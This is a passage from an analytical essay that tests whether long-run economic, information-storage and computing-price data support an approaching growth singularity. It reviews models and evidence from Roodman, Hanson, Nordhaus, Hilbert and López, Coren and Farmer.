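Roodman built a new series, taking most of the early population figures from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. For income, he assumed a subsistence level of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, used Maddison's estimates where they existed, and filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. Of the 22 dates up to 1500, only three have an income estimate from Maddison, and Roodman interpolated 18 of the others. This assumption makes average income fall slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer.

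The guesses about income per person don't matter much, because population accounts for nearly all of the early growth. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population in this series rose 110-fold and income per person only 1.6-fold. But this also means that the ancient output estimates mostly reflect the population estimates and share their large errors.

### Roodman's model

The equation describes how output changes over a very short time:

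dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP and dt is the short interval. The first part of the equation is expected growth, where s measures how productively the economy reinvests its output, B is the scale exponent, and δ allows for a steady loss, such as forgotten knowledge. The second part is chance, where dW is a random step up or down and σ sets its size. Dividing expected growth by Y gives an expected growth rate of s·Y^B + δ. Without δ and the random part, this is the power-law equation from the first section.

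Unlike the errors around a fitted curve, random shocks in this model affect later growth. A plague that halves output also lowers the growth rate that follows, so it can delay later growth by centuries. When Roodman ran the fitted model many times from 10,000 BCE, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one run and still hadn't done so by the year 5000 in others.

The equation has a known solution for the probability of each output level at a later date, given the current level. Roodman could therefore calculate how probable each data point was given the one before it, and choose the constants that made the whole record most probable. He gave the oldest points about a third of the weight of modern ones.

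The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%. A statistical test firmly rejects constant exponential growth over the whole period. Starting from 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the possible futures, and the 95% range for this median is about 16 years on either side. The calculated chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this figure assumes that the equation is true and will remain so.

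The result depends on which data go in:

| First year | Data after 1950 | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because language probably changed how technology spreads, and a series that starts earlier would mix the periods before and after that change. He uses ten-year steps because short booms and recessions could bias B downwards. Both choices are reasonable, but adding the years in between moves the date by 26 years, and it shouldn't move much if the equation were right.

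Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the projected date. When Roodman multiplied the earliest figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the date moved to 2043. Dividing them instead moved it to 2050. Recent data matter far more. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so including the next 19 years made it 16 years later. Johansen and Sornette's date, based on population, moved in much the same way.

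### Growth since 1960

The shift occurs because the world economy has grown more slowly than the equation requires. The middle column below gives the growth rate that the fitted constants imply at the start of each period, and the last column gives the average rate in Roodman's data.

| Period | Growth implied by the constants | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% a year | 0.5% a year |
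| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The constants imply growth of about 7% for 2019, but output rose by 2.9% that year. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth soon returning to the curve. With growth of 2.9% and B still at 0.55, the waiting-time formula from the first section gives a date around 2080. On the median path, growth would reach about 9% a year by 2027 and 18% by 2037, so it should be possible to reject that path long before 2047.

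In Roodman's calculations, the slowdown is only weak evidence against the equation because the equation allows so much randomness. At the 2019 level of output, its constants imply random shocks of about 10% in a typical year, but in his data yearly growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. Roodman warns that the equation ties the size of the shocks to B, which keeps the mathematics manageable but may misrepresent how random history is.

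Roodman also ran a series of hindcasts. In one, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, a two-sided p-value of about 0.1. One miss of that size is weak evidence against the model. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the preceding data points to the fit. Three such results in a row would occur only about 1% of the time in a series of 14 independent points. All four results since 1990 were low. The errors are serially correlated, as they would be if growth had jumped in the nineteenth century and then settled at a new rate.

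Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. Standard growth models predict steady growth largely because they assume that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever happens to the economy. When he lets output affect technology and every other input, steady growth almost never occurs, and the simulated economy usually explodes or decays. In another simulation, he adds natural resources that production uses up, and output surges and then collapses.

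This interpretation avoids the absurd prediction of infinite output, but it is much harder to test because both a boom and a collapse would support it. It also has to account for US output per person, which has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman concedes that his framework explains the long acceleration more easily than these two centuries of steady growth.

### Hanson's separate growth modes

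The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a different description of the same history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats it as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. A new way of living starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows at its own constant rate, and eventually becomes large enough to set the rate for the whole. In his preferred version there are three such modes:

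| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

An extra constant for each transition controls how abrupt it is. The change to farming comes out sharp, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. The change to industry comes out very gradual. A simpler version adds up four exponentials, with the third doubling every 58 years and the fourth every 15.

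Hanson used De Long's output series with different figures for the earliest population. The simpler version of his curve had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favours Hanson's curve too much, because four exponentials have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has two or three.

He also fitted both versions to data up to 1900 and used them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The simpler version predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred version only 22-fold, while the growth in his data was 37-fold. The simpler version's close match is impressive, although De Long's allowance for better goods probably accounts for about half of the 37-fold rise.

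The preferred version has fit the data less well since. Its formula makes total growth the average of the old and new modes' rates when the two modes are equally large, which gives about 5.5% a year in 2020. Growth in Roodman's data was 2.9% in 2019, and De Long's allowance would add only about 0.7 percentage points. The simpler version, whose industrial mode grows at 4.7% a year, comes closer.

Hanson then estimated that if another jump sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones did in his preferred version, output would double every one to three weeks. Most of his estimates for when this might happen fall between 2067 and 2120, but two, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. Two or three past transitions are too few to predict the speed or date of the next one with much confidence.

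### Whether the jumps were separate

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the evidence can't show that growth was hyperbolic before the Industrial Revolution. He traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older atlas. Roodman's figures for that period come from the same atlas, so the objection applies to both. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological data and found them, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

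The early acceleration of population growth in Roodman's table depends on its estimate of 168 million people in the year 1, which is at the low end of modern estimates. With that figure, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.064% a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 250 million, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration disappears.

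In a reply to Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for these centuries are probably too noisy to use, but he still preferred a model of continuous acceleration. He argued that several exponentials need more constants than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. He also noted that growth kept speeding up for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that a few clean exponentials fit that period badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused some of the growth after 1500.

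They also disagreed about what to test. Garfinkel's essay examines the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which is B = 1. Roodman objected that the important question is whether B is above zero, because any positive value leads to a singularity. Rejecting B = 1 doesn't rule out Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel did fit a curve to population before 1700 without fixing B, and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both zero and positive values.

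Roodman is right that a test of B = 1 is too narrow for the question in Garfinkel's title. But a positive B doesn't establish a smooth law, because an economy that grew at 0.05% a year for thousands of years and then switched to 3% would also produce a positive B. Roodman's test rejects one constant growth rate for all of history, but it doesn't compare his equation with a few constant rates separated by jumps, which is the alternative that Garfinkel and Hanson propose.

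Growth that speeds up in separate jumps can still reach a singularity. In Hanson's preferred version, each new mode grows more than 100 times as fast as the one before and takes over after output has doubled about eight or nine times. If this continued, a mode that doubled every two weeks would last about four months, the next about a day, and the one after that minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time, just as infinitely many doublings do in hyperbolic growth. Roodman makes the same point about Hanson's model. Hanson thinks that an infinite series of modes is unreasonable to expect and that growth would soon meet physical limits.

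Hanson's steps follow a rough scaling rule. Growth became 246 times as fast after output rose about 480-fold under hunting, and 144 times as fast after it rose about 190-fold under farming. A smooth curve through these steps would have a B of about 0.9. The argument over jumps is therefore mainly about whether another one will come. A continuous law implies that growth alone will bring further acceleration, whereas there have been at most two or three jumps and there is no agreed reason to expect another.

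### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks instead for signs of a singularity in the modern economy. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year and asks whether cheap computing could cause it. Roodman's median path would exceed that rate in about 2038.

Nordhaus's argument depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, especially labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1.25, a 1% fall in the relative price of computing makes firms use 1.25% more of it relative to labour. Computing then takes up a growing share of costs as its price falls. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and even very rapid progress in computing eventually has little effect on total growth because labour limits output.

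In one simulation he assumed a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth stayed modest for decades, then rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose faster and faster, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

He first checked consumer demand. If people spent a growing share of their money on goods with rapidly falling prices, the fast-improving industries would pull up overall growth. Across 89 categories of US spending from 1929 to 2012, the opposite happened, and the shift slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, demand alone couldn't cause a singularity anyway. The main tests concern production:

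| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found in US data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour exceeds 1 | Close to 1, and the data can't show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
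| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960, then levelled off | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but over a century away |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology, if official statistics miss gains inside it | No broad acceleration | Negative |

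The two positive results are weaker than they look. Capital's share of income can rise for reasons unrelated to computing, such as housing costs, and Nordhaus says economists don't understand the increase well. Computers and related equipment had also recently become a smaller share of information capital.

His waiting times may also be too long. He calculated them by extending the trends at their recent pace until capital received 80% of income or information made up 80% of capital. But his theory predicts that the changes will speed up, so if the mechanism were at work, extending the trends in a straight line would give too late a date. The simulation also shows that growth can look ordinary for decades before it takes off. The tests are therefore good evidence that no singularity was under way when he ran them, but much weaker evidence about the second half of this century.

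Nordhaus's data end in about 2015, before the surge of investment in AI, and some of his tests would respond to it more readily than others. Building data centres raises information capital's share almost automatically, and it adds to measured output while construction lasts, whether or not the finished centres make anyone more productive. A rise in either would be weak evidence of a singularity. Productivity growth that kept rising for a decade or more would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it spread to industries that use AI but don't produce it. That growth would also have to exceed its 1950s peak to count as more than a recovery.

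## Counts of information stored, sent and computed

Information can be counted in bits, so it reflects technology more directly than population or output does. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates how much information the world's devices could store, send and compute from 1986 to 2007. Per person, storage grew by 23% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28% and general-purpose computing by 58%, so they doubled every 40, 34 and 18 months. Broadcasting, mostly television, grew by only 6% per person. Because population was also growing, total storage grew by about 25% a year and total computing by 61%.

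### How the count works

Hilbert and López listed 60 technologies, from newspapers and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones. For each, they multiplied the number of devices in use by the performance of a typical device. They drew on 1,120 sources and filled occasional gaps by interpolation.

Disk space is a poor measure of information over time because compression improved. A good program compresses video, for example, by storing only the differences between neighbouring frames, which are often nearly identical. Hilbert and López converted everything to "optimally compressed" bits, the space the content would need with the best compression available in 2007. By this measure, a megabyte of disk space filled with video held one megabyte of information in 2007, 0.45 in 2000, 0.33 in 1993 and 0.017 in 1986. They assume that nobody compressed video in 1986. Better compression also tripled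 the information a given internet connection could carry between 1986 and 2007, an increase of about 5% a year.

Computing has no comparable unit, so they counted instructions per second. This count leaves out gains from better software, which can do the same task with fewer instructions.

The storage and computing totals also differ from the communication total in that they count installed capacity, whether or not it was used, while the communication total counts only the traffic people sent or received. People used less than a tenth of the computing capacity. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) calculate that if every internet subscription had run at full speed throughout 2007, they would have carried 13.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, or 1,000 exabytes), 200 times the actual traffic.

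### Whether growth was speeding up

Statistics on compression were so scarce that Hilbert and López made full estimates of storage and communication for only four years, which gives three growth rates for each quantity. The rates below come from their published totals, not their per-person figures.

| Growth per year | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 29% | 19% | 27% |
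| Two-way telecommunication | 8% | 25% | 62% |
| General-purpose computers | 47% | 82% | 56% |
| All computers counted | 63% | 87% | 95% |

The growth rate of storage didn't keep rising, as a singularity would require, and growth in general-purpose computing peaked in the late 1990s.

Telecommunication did accelerate, and a power law that becomes infinite in about 2010 passes exactly through its totals for 1993, 2000 and 2007. The acceleration came mainly from the spread of broadband, which multiplied the world's telecommunication capacity by 29 in seven years. That spread gave no reason to expect an even larger jump in the next seven years.

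The last row of the table adds specialized chips, such as the microcontrollers in household appliances and the graphics chips that draw images on a screen. Microcontrollers supplied most of this capacity in 1986, but by 2007 graphics chips supplied 97% of it. As in Hanson's sum of exponentials, the total grows at a rising rate as its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. The changing mix of chips could therefore account for the entire rise in this row's growth rate without an approaching singularity.

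### Computing since 2007

Hilbert later updated the figures for storage and telecommunication, but there seems to be no equally broad count of computing after 2007. The best recent data cover only AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company accounts and converts them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion is based on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

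The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put installed capacity above 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. This is far faster than the growth in any row of the table, but the industry is new and started small.

Growth in this industry has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of further slowing aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

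The growth rate of computing capacity also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also reflects memory and the connections between chips.

We can use the AI figures for a rough check on computing as a whole. An H100 performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so 15 million of them have about 150 times the capacity of all the computers that Hilbert and López counted in 2007. That total grew by 81% a year from 1986 to 2007. If it had kept growing at that rate, the world would now have the equivalent of more than four billion H100s, or one for every two people. Even if phones, laptops and all other devices have ten times the capacity of the AI chips, the total has grown by only about 51% a year since 2007. An 8-bit operation isn't the same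 as an instruction, but treating them as equal would have to understate today's capacity by a factor of nearly 30 for growth to have stayed at 81%.

Growth in total computing has therefore probably slowed. If computing had followed a power law ending in 2045, Kurzweil's date, its growth rate would have doubled between 2007 and 2026, because the years remaining halved from 38 to 19.

### Capacity, content and knowledge

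Hilbert and López count copies as well as originals, so a video saved twice on one disk counts twice, even though the second copy adds no new content. They chose not to separate new information from copies because almost everything people write or record recombines something older, which makes it hard to tell the two apart.

Their 2012 paper proposes a thought experiment in which someone puts all the world's files on one giant disk and runs a program that replaces each repeated passage, song or scene with a short instruction to copy the first instance. The space still in use would measure the unique content, though nobody can do this in practice.

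An earlier project at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to count only new information. It found that television stations produced about 31 million hours of original programmes in 2002, or 69 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte). Hilbert and López estimate that the world's television sets displayed 1.1 million petabytes in 2000, around 16,000 times as much. beSpacific's *New Study on the Information Explosion* (2003) reports that the Berkeley team found that new stored information grew by about 30% a year from 1999 to 2002. This is similar to the growth in storage capacity, but three years are too few to show that the two always grow together.

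The amount of unique content also doesn't measure knowledge. Hilbert and López count about 750 times as many bits in a spoken word as in a written one, because a recording also captures the speaker's voice and tone. By their measure, a minute of television contains as many bits as roughly 12 million written words. If a university replaced its textbooks with filmed lectures, it would store far more information, but its students might learn nothing more. Hilbert and López accept that bits don't measure value, but argue that researchers must count them before they can study what each is worth.

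### Digital information and DNA

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) compare digital storage with the information in living things in *Information in the Biosphere*. They estimate that the world stored about 5 zettabytes in 2014, about 500 times the amount needed to record every living person's genome. They also calculate that digital storage will match all the DNA in all the cells on Earth in about 110 years.

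The estimate for 2014 is extrapolated from the earlier inventory, so it can't show whether growth changed after 2007. Storage would also have had to grow by about 50% a year to get from Hilbert and López's 295 exabytes in 2007 to 5 zettabytes in 2014, well above the assumed rate of 30–38%. The 110-year figure uses the top of that range, and growth of 30% a year would lengthen it to about 135 years.

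The two comparisons also treat copies differently. The first counts each person's genome once, while the second counts the DNA in every cell, although the trillions of cells in one body carry nearly the same sequence. The second date therefore comes from comparing two huge stocks of copies.

Gillings and colleagues suggest that digital and biological information might merge or compete in a transition as important as the origin of language. That may happen, but it would be weak evidence of it if the amount of digital information matched the amount of biological information, because any quantity that grows exponentially eventually passes a fixed level.

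### Vopson's information catastrophe

In *The information catastrophe* (2020), the physicist Melvin Vopson asks when the growth of digital information will run into physical limits. He starts from IBM's estimate that the world produces 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes a day and assumes constant percentage growth. At 20% a year, the accumulated bits would outnumber the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms on Earth in about 340 years.

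Power would run short earlier. By Landauer's principle, creating or erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. Vopson assumes that future devices will reach this minimum and calculates when information production would need as much power as the whole world uses today, 18.5 terawatts. But he writes this as 18.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is a thousand times too high, and uses that figure to calculate his dates. The last column gives the corrected dates.

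| Growth per year | Bits outnumber atoms | Power limit, as published | Power limit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 years | 5,200 years | 4,500 years |
| 5% | 1,200 years | 1,060 years | 920 years |
| 20% | 340 years | 285 years | 246 years |
| 50% | 150 years | 130 years | 110 years |

At 20% growth, a thousandfold error moves the date by only about 40 years, while changing the growth rate from 20% to 5% moves it by almost 700 years. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumption of constant growth than on the physics.

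His third limit is the point at which digital information would make up half the planet's mass. It depends on a stored bit having mass, which he says no experiment has confirmed.

Vopson's "singularity point" is the moment when bits outnumber atoms. His curve is an ordinary exponential, so the date only marks a chosen threshold, as Kurzweil's does. The calculation does show that growth at 20% a year can't continue for many centuries, and Vopson allows that it may level off. Cirkovic (2022) replies in *The Information Catastrophe and Space Settlement* that settling space would provide more material and colder places to run computers. At 20% annual growth, though, even a million times as much material would delay the limit by only 76 years.

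### Coren's law of information growth

Richard Coren, the engineer whose list of transitions Modis also analysed, claimed to find a law of information growth running from the Big Bang to the computer. Unlike Vopson's curve, Coren's law has a singularity date. *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (Coren, 2001) lists 13 events, numbered from 0. The first three are the Big Bang, the origin of life and the appearance of cells with a nucleus. The next six follow human ancestry from mammals to modern humans, and the last four are civilization, writing, printing and digital computing.

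He didn't measure the information in any of them. He plotted only their dates, and fitted events 0 to 10 with

log t = 10.2 − 0.665k

where t is the number of years before the present and k is the event's number. Each event is therefore about 4.6 times closer to the end point than the one before. This is the same kind of formula as Panov's, with a different factor.

Coren found the line first and then identified the quantity behind it. The most recent events clearly involve information, so he concluded that information must underlie the whole series. For the Big Bang, he argues that the expanding universe could have become more disordered than it did, and he treats the shortfall as stored information. For mammals, he cites the neocortex, the part of the brain that he links with memory and reasoning. For apes, he lists only the living groups and describes no change in information. Bits of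 disorder in the early universe, genes, brains and printed books have no common unit here, so even a perfectly straight line would not measure how much information there was. Coren admits that no generally useful definition of information covers every stage.

Printing and computing fell below the line when Coren measured dates from 2000. He moved the reference point to 2135 to bring them closer, and this became the date on which the series converges. On the fitted line, printing alone would put the convergence in about 2222 and computing alone in about 2111. The next transition would come around 2099. Coren thinks it will involve information technology but doesn't say how, so almost any major invention near that date could count as the transition.

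The choice of events also helps to produce the line. Events 3 to 8 are increasingly narrow biological categories that contain modern humans, from the class of mammals to our own subspecies. A narrower category usually appeared more recently than the one that contains it, so such dates would crowd toward the present for almost any living species. Coren leaves out the order of primates, a standard category, but includes the superfamily of apes. He also dates cells with a nucleus to 500–800 million years ago, when animals diversified. That date fits his line, but Gillings and colleagues place the first such cells about two billion years earlier.

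Coren acknowledges some "culling" of the data and says the theory guided his selection. He derives the theory from a series of logistic curves, each starting where the last levels off. But in his equations the waiting times shrink by a factor that grows at each step, which would bend the line downward. He gets a straight line only because he then adds up the times as if the factor were constant. He says the pattern can stand as an empirical result without the derivation, but it would then rest entirely on events he chose with the line in mind.

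## Price and performance records of technologies

The price of a fixed amount of computing is easier to measure than knowledge or complexity, and analysts can often follow such prices for decades. These records can show whether individual technologies improve at a rising rate, as long as the unit means the same thing throughout.

Kurzweil based much of his case on a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each one, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially.

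Three doubling times are too few to establish that pattern. If each is dated to the middle of its period, they lie close to a straight line that reaches zero around 2010, which would be a singularity date. If the one-year doubling time is dated to 2001 instead, a line through the last two points reaches zero in 2044. Kurzweil's own curve, which never becomes infinite, also fits them.

### What Moore's law measures

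Kurzweil treated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the latest of five stages in computing. The first four used mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a new kind of hardware to continue the growth.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi argues that the law never accurately described the industry, partly because its meaning kept changing. In 1965 Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and predicted a doubling about every two years. By the 1990s people used "Moore's Law" to mean that processor power, or computing power at a fixed cost, doubled every 18 months.

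Tuomi also questions Moore's evidence. In 1975 Moore calculated that chips had become 20 times larger since 1959 and their components 32 times denser, which together explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip. He had predicted about 64,000 components, so he credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design. But the chip he used as his example stored only 16,384 bits, and he plotted it at about 32,000 components.

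This error hardly affects the growth rate. Reaching 32,000 components instead of 64,000 in 16 years changes the doubling time from 12 months to 13. The changing definition is a bigger problem, because a writer can choose whichever version fits the data. Kurzweil's chart avoids this problem by using speed per dollar throughout, and he calls transistor size one of several contributing factors.

Moore's law may also have held partly because companies aimed to meet it. According to Mollick (2006), companies turned its predictions into production goals, and meeting those goals seemed to confirm the law. Tuomi doubts that the law drove the industry in this way. If it did, the steady growth would be weaker evidence of a natural law of technology, since firms could stop meeting the targets once doing so became too expensive.

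### Two centuries of computing prices

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compiled a larger series of 253 devices. His unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. For early machines he relied mainly on the time they took to add, and for modern ones on standard test programs. Linking such different tests could introduce a growing error, so he checked his index by having a colleague time an ordinary computer on simple arithmetic. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion in the index.

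The price of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Before the break, the fitted rate of decline was 0.6% a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Kurzweil's first period, 1910 to 1950, spans this break. Doubling every three years for 40 years would give a 10,000-fold improvement. In Nordhaus's data, the median cost of a million units of computing power fell only from $92 for machines of 1900–1939 to $26 for those of the 1940s. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, but that is far too little to explain the gap. Kurzweil and Nordhaus probably differ largely because they chose different machines and gave different weight to the late 1940s.

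*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended this kind of record to 2022, with separate figures for central processors and graphics chips. The table converts the published rates into the time the cost of computing took to halve.

| Series | Period | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, all computers | 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| | 1955–1965 | 20 months |
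| | 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| | 1975–1985 | 39 months |
| | 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| | 1995–2006 | 14 months |
| Coyle and Hampton, central processors | 2000–2005 | 19 months |
| | 2005–2015 | 40 months |
| | 2015–2022 | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, graphics chips | 2006–2015 | 25 months |
| | 2015–2022 | 44 months |

The halving times lengthened for four decades after the war, fell sharply in the late 1980s and then lengthened again. If the growth rate had kept rising, they would have kept shrinking. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. The later slowdown has a clearer cause. Until about 2004, engineers could put more transistors into the same area without using more power. After that, heat limited how fast each processor could run, and manufacturers added more processors to each chip instead.

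The 21-year halving time for central processors exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four tests, one of which found that the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year, possibly because of demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic. Without that test, the halving time is nearly eight years. Graphics chips, the closest match to the new hardware Kurzweil expected, did better, but their progress also slowed after 2015.

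These figures allow a retrospective test of his claim. Doubling every year from 2000 to 2022 would have multiplied computing per dollar about four million times, and a rising growth rate would have multiplied it more. The data show an improvement of about 800-fold, using central processors until 2006 and graphics chips afterwards. Coyle and Hampton measured graphics chips at a higher numerical precision than much AI work needs, so they missed some gains from lower-precision arithmetic. But even another hundredfold gain would leave the total far below four million. The data end before most of the recent surge in spending on AI chips, which could have changed prices in either direction.

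### Faster than exponential, but by which curve?

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) makes the strongest statistical case for acceleration. It uses six series, one for performance and one for performance per dollar in each of data storage, transmission and calculation. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. Each series includes only results that beat every earlier one, so it traces the best available technology.

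The main curve is the power law from the first section, in which growth is proportional to y^(1+B). Its solution can be written as

y = [1 − B·(a + s·t)]^(−1/B)

where a sets the starting level and s the growth rate when y is 1. Since B = 0 is the exponential, testing whether B differs from zero tests it directly. If B is positive, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69·B years every year until it reaches zero. Nagy and colleagues also allowed errors to persist from year to year, which makes the test fairer than ordinary least squares.

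B was significantly above zero in all six series, so constant exponential growth describes the whole record poorly. But the estimated singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

They then compared the power law with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a single break. They scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra constants. Compared with the power law, the broken exponential scored better in five of the six series and the double exponential scored worse in four. The differences were too small to choose among the three curves, of which only the power law has a singularity.

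Nagy and colleagues object to forecasting with a broken exponential because a trend that has broken once could break again. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the alternative is true. In computing, the break Nordhaus found coincides with the change to electronic machines in the 1940s, which is independent evidence of a break. The data were also published in 2006, so they include the rapid progress of the 1990s but almost none of the later slowdown.

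### Moore's law and Wright's law as forecasts

Researchers have also run hindcasts on many technologies at once, using two simple rules.

The first rule generalizes Moore's law and says that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. The second is Wright's law. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts, Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of making a given aeroplane design fell as a power of the number already built:

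cost = a·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, a sets the scale and w measures how quickly producers learn. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%.

Under Moore's law costs fall because time passes, while under Wright's law they fall only because people produce more. But if cumulative production grows exponentially, costs also fall exponentially with time under Wright's law. For example, if cumulative production doubles every seven years, a 20% cost reduction per doubling is about 3% a year.

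Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules in this way on 62 technologies. The two did almost equally well, because production usually did grow exponentially. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two rules' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The data therefore can't show which rule describes the real cause. If Wright's does, steady progress depends on continued growth in production, and accelerating progress would normally require that growth to speed up.

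### Technology as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. As in Roodman's model of world output, each shock has a lasting effect.

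Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The variance of the error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year, and the second comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster repeats every year. If the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the second term is as large as the first after five years and four times as large after 20.

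Farmer and Lafond hindcast 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from just six years of data. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. The difference disappeared when they let each shock partly carry over into the next year, with a strength of 0.63 for all technologies.

Their forecast for solar panels, for example, starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.10 a year, with shocks that had a standard deviation of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the median forecast is 0.82·e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The simple formula gives this forecast a standard deviation of 0.15·√(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76, on the logarithmic scale. If shocks carry over from one year to the next, the standard deviation is 1.03. The table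 gives forecasts for several dates, assuming that shocks carry over.

| Year | Median forecast per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 |

The trend is steep, but there is still about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

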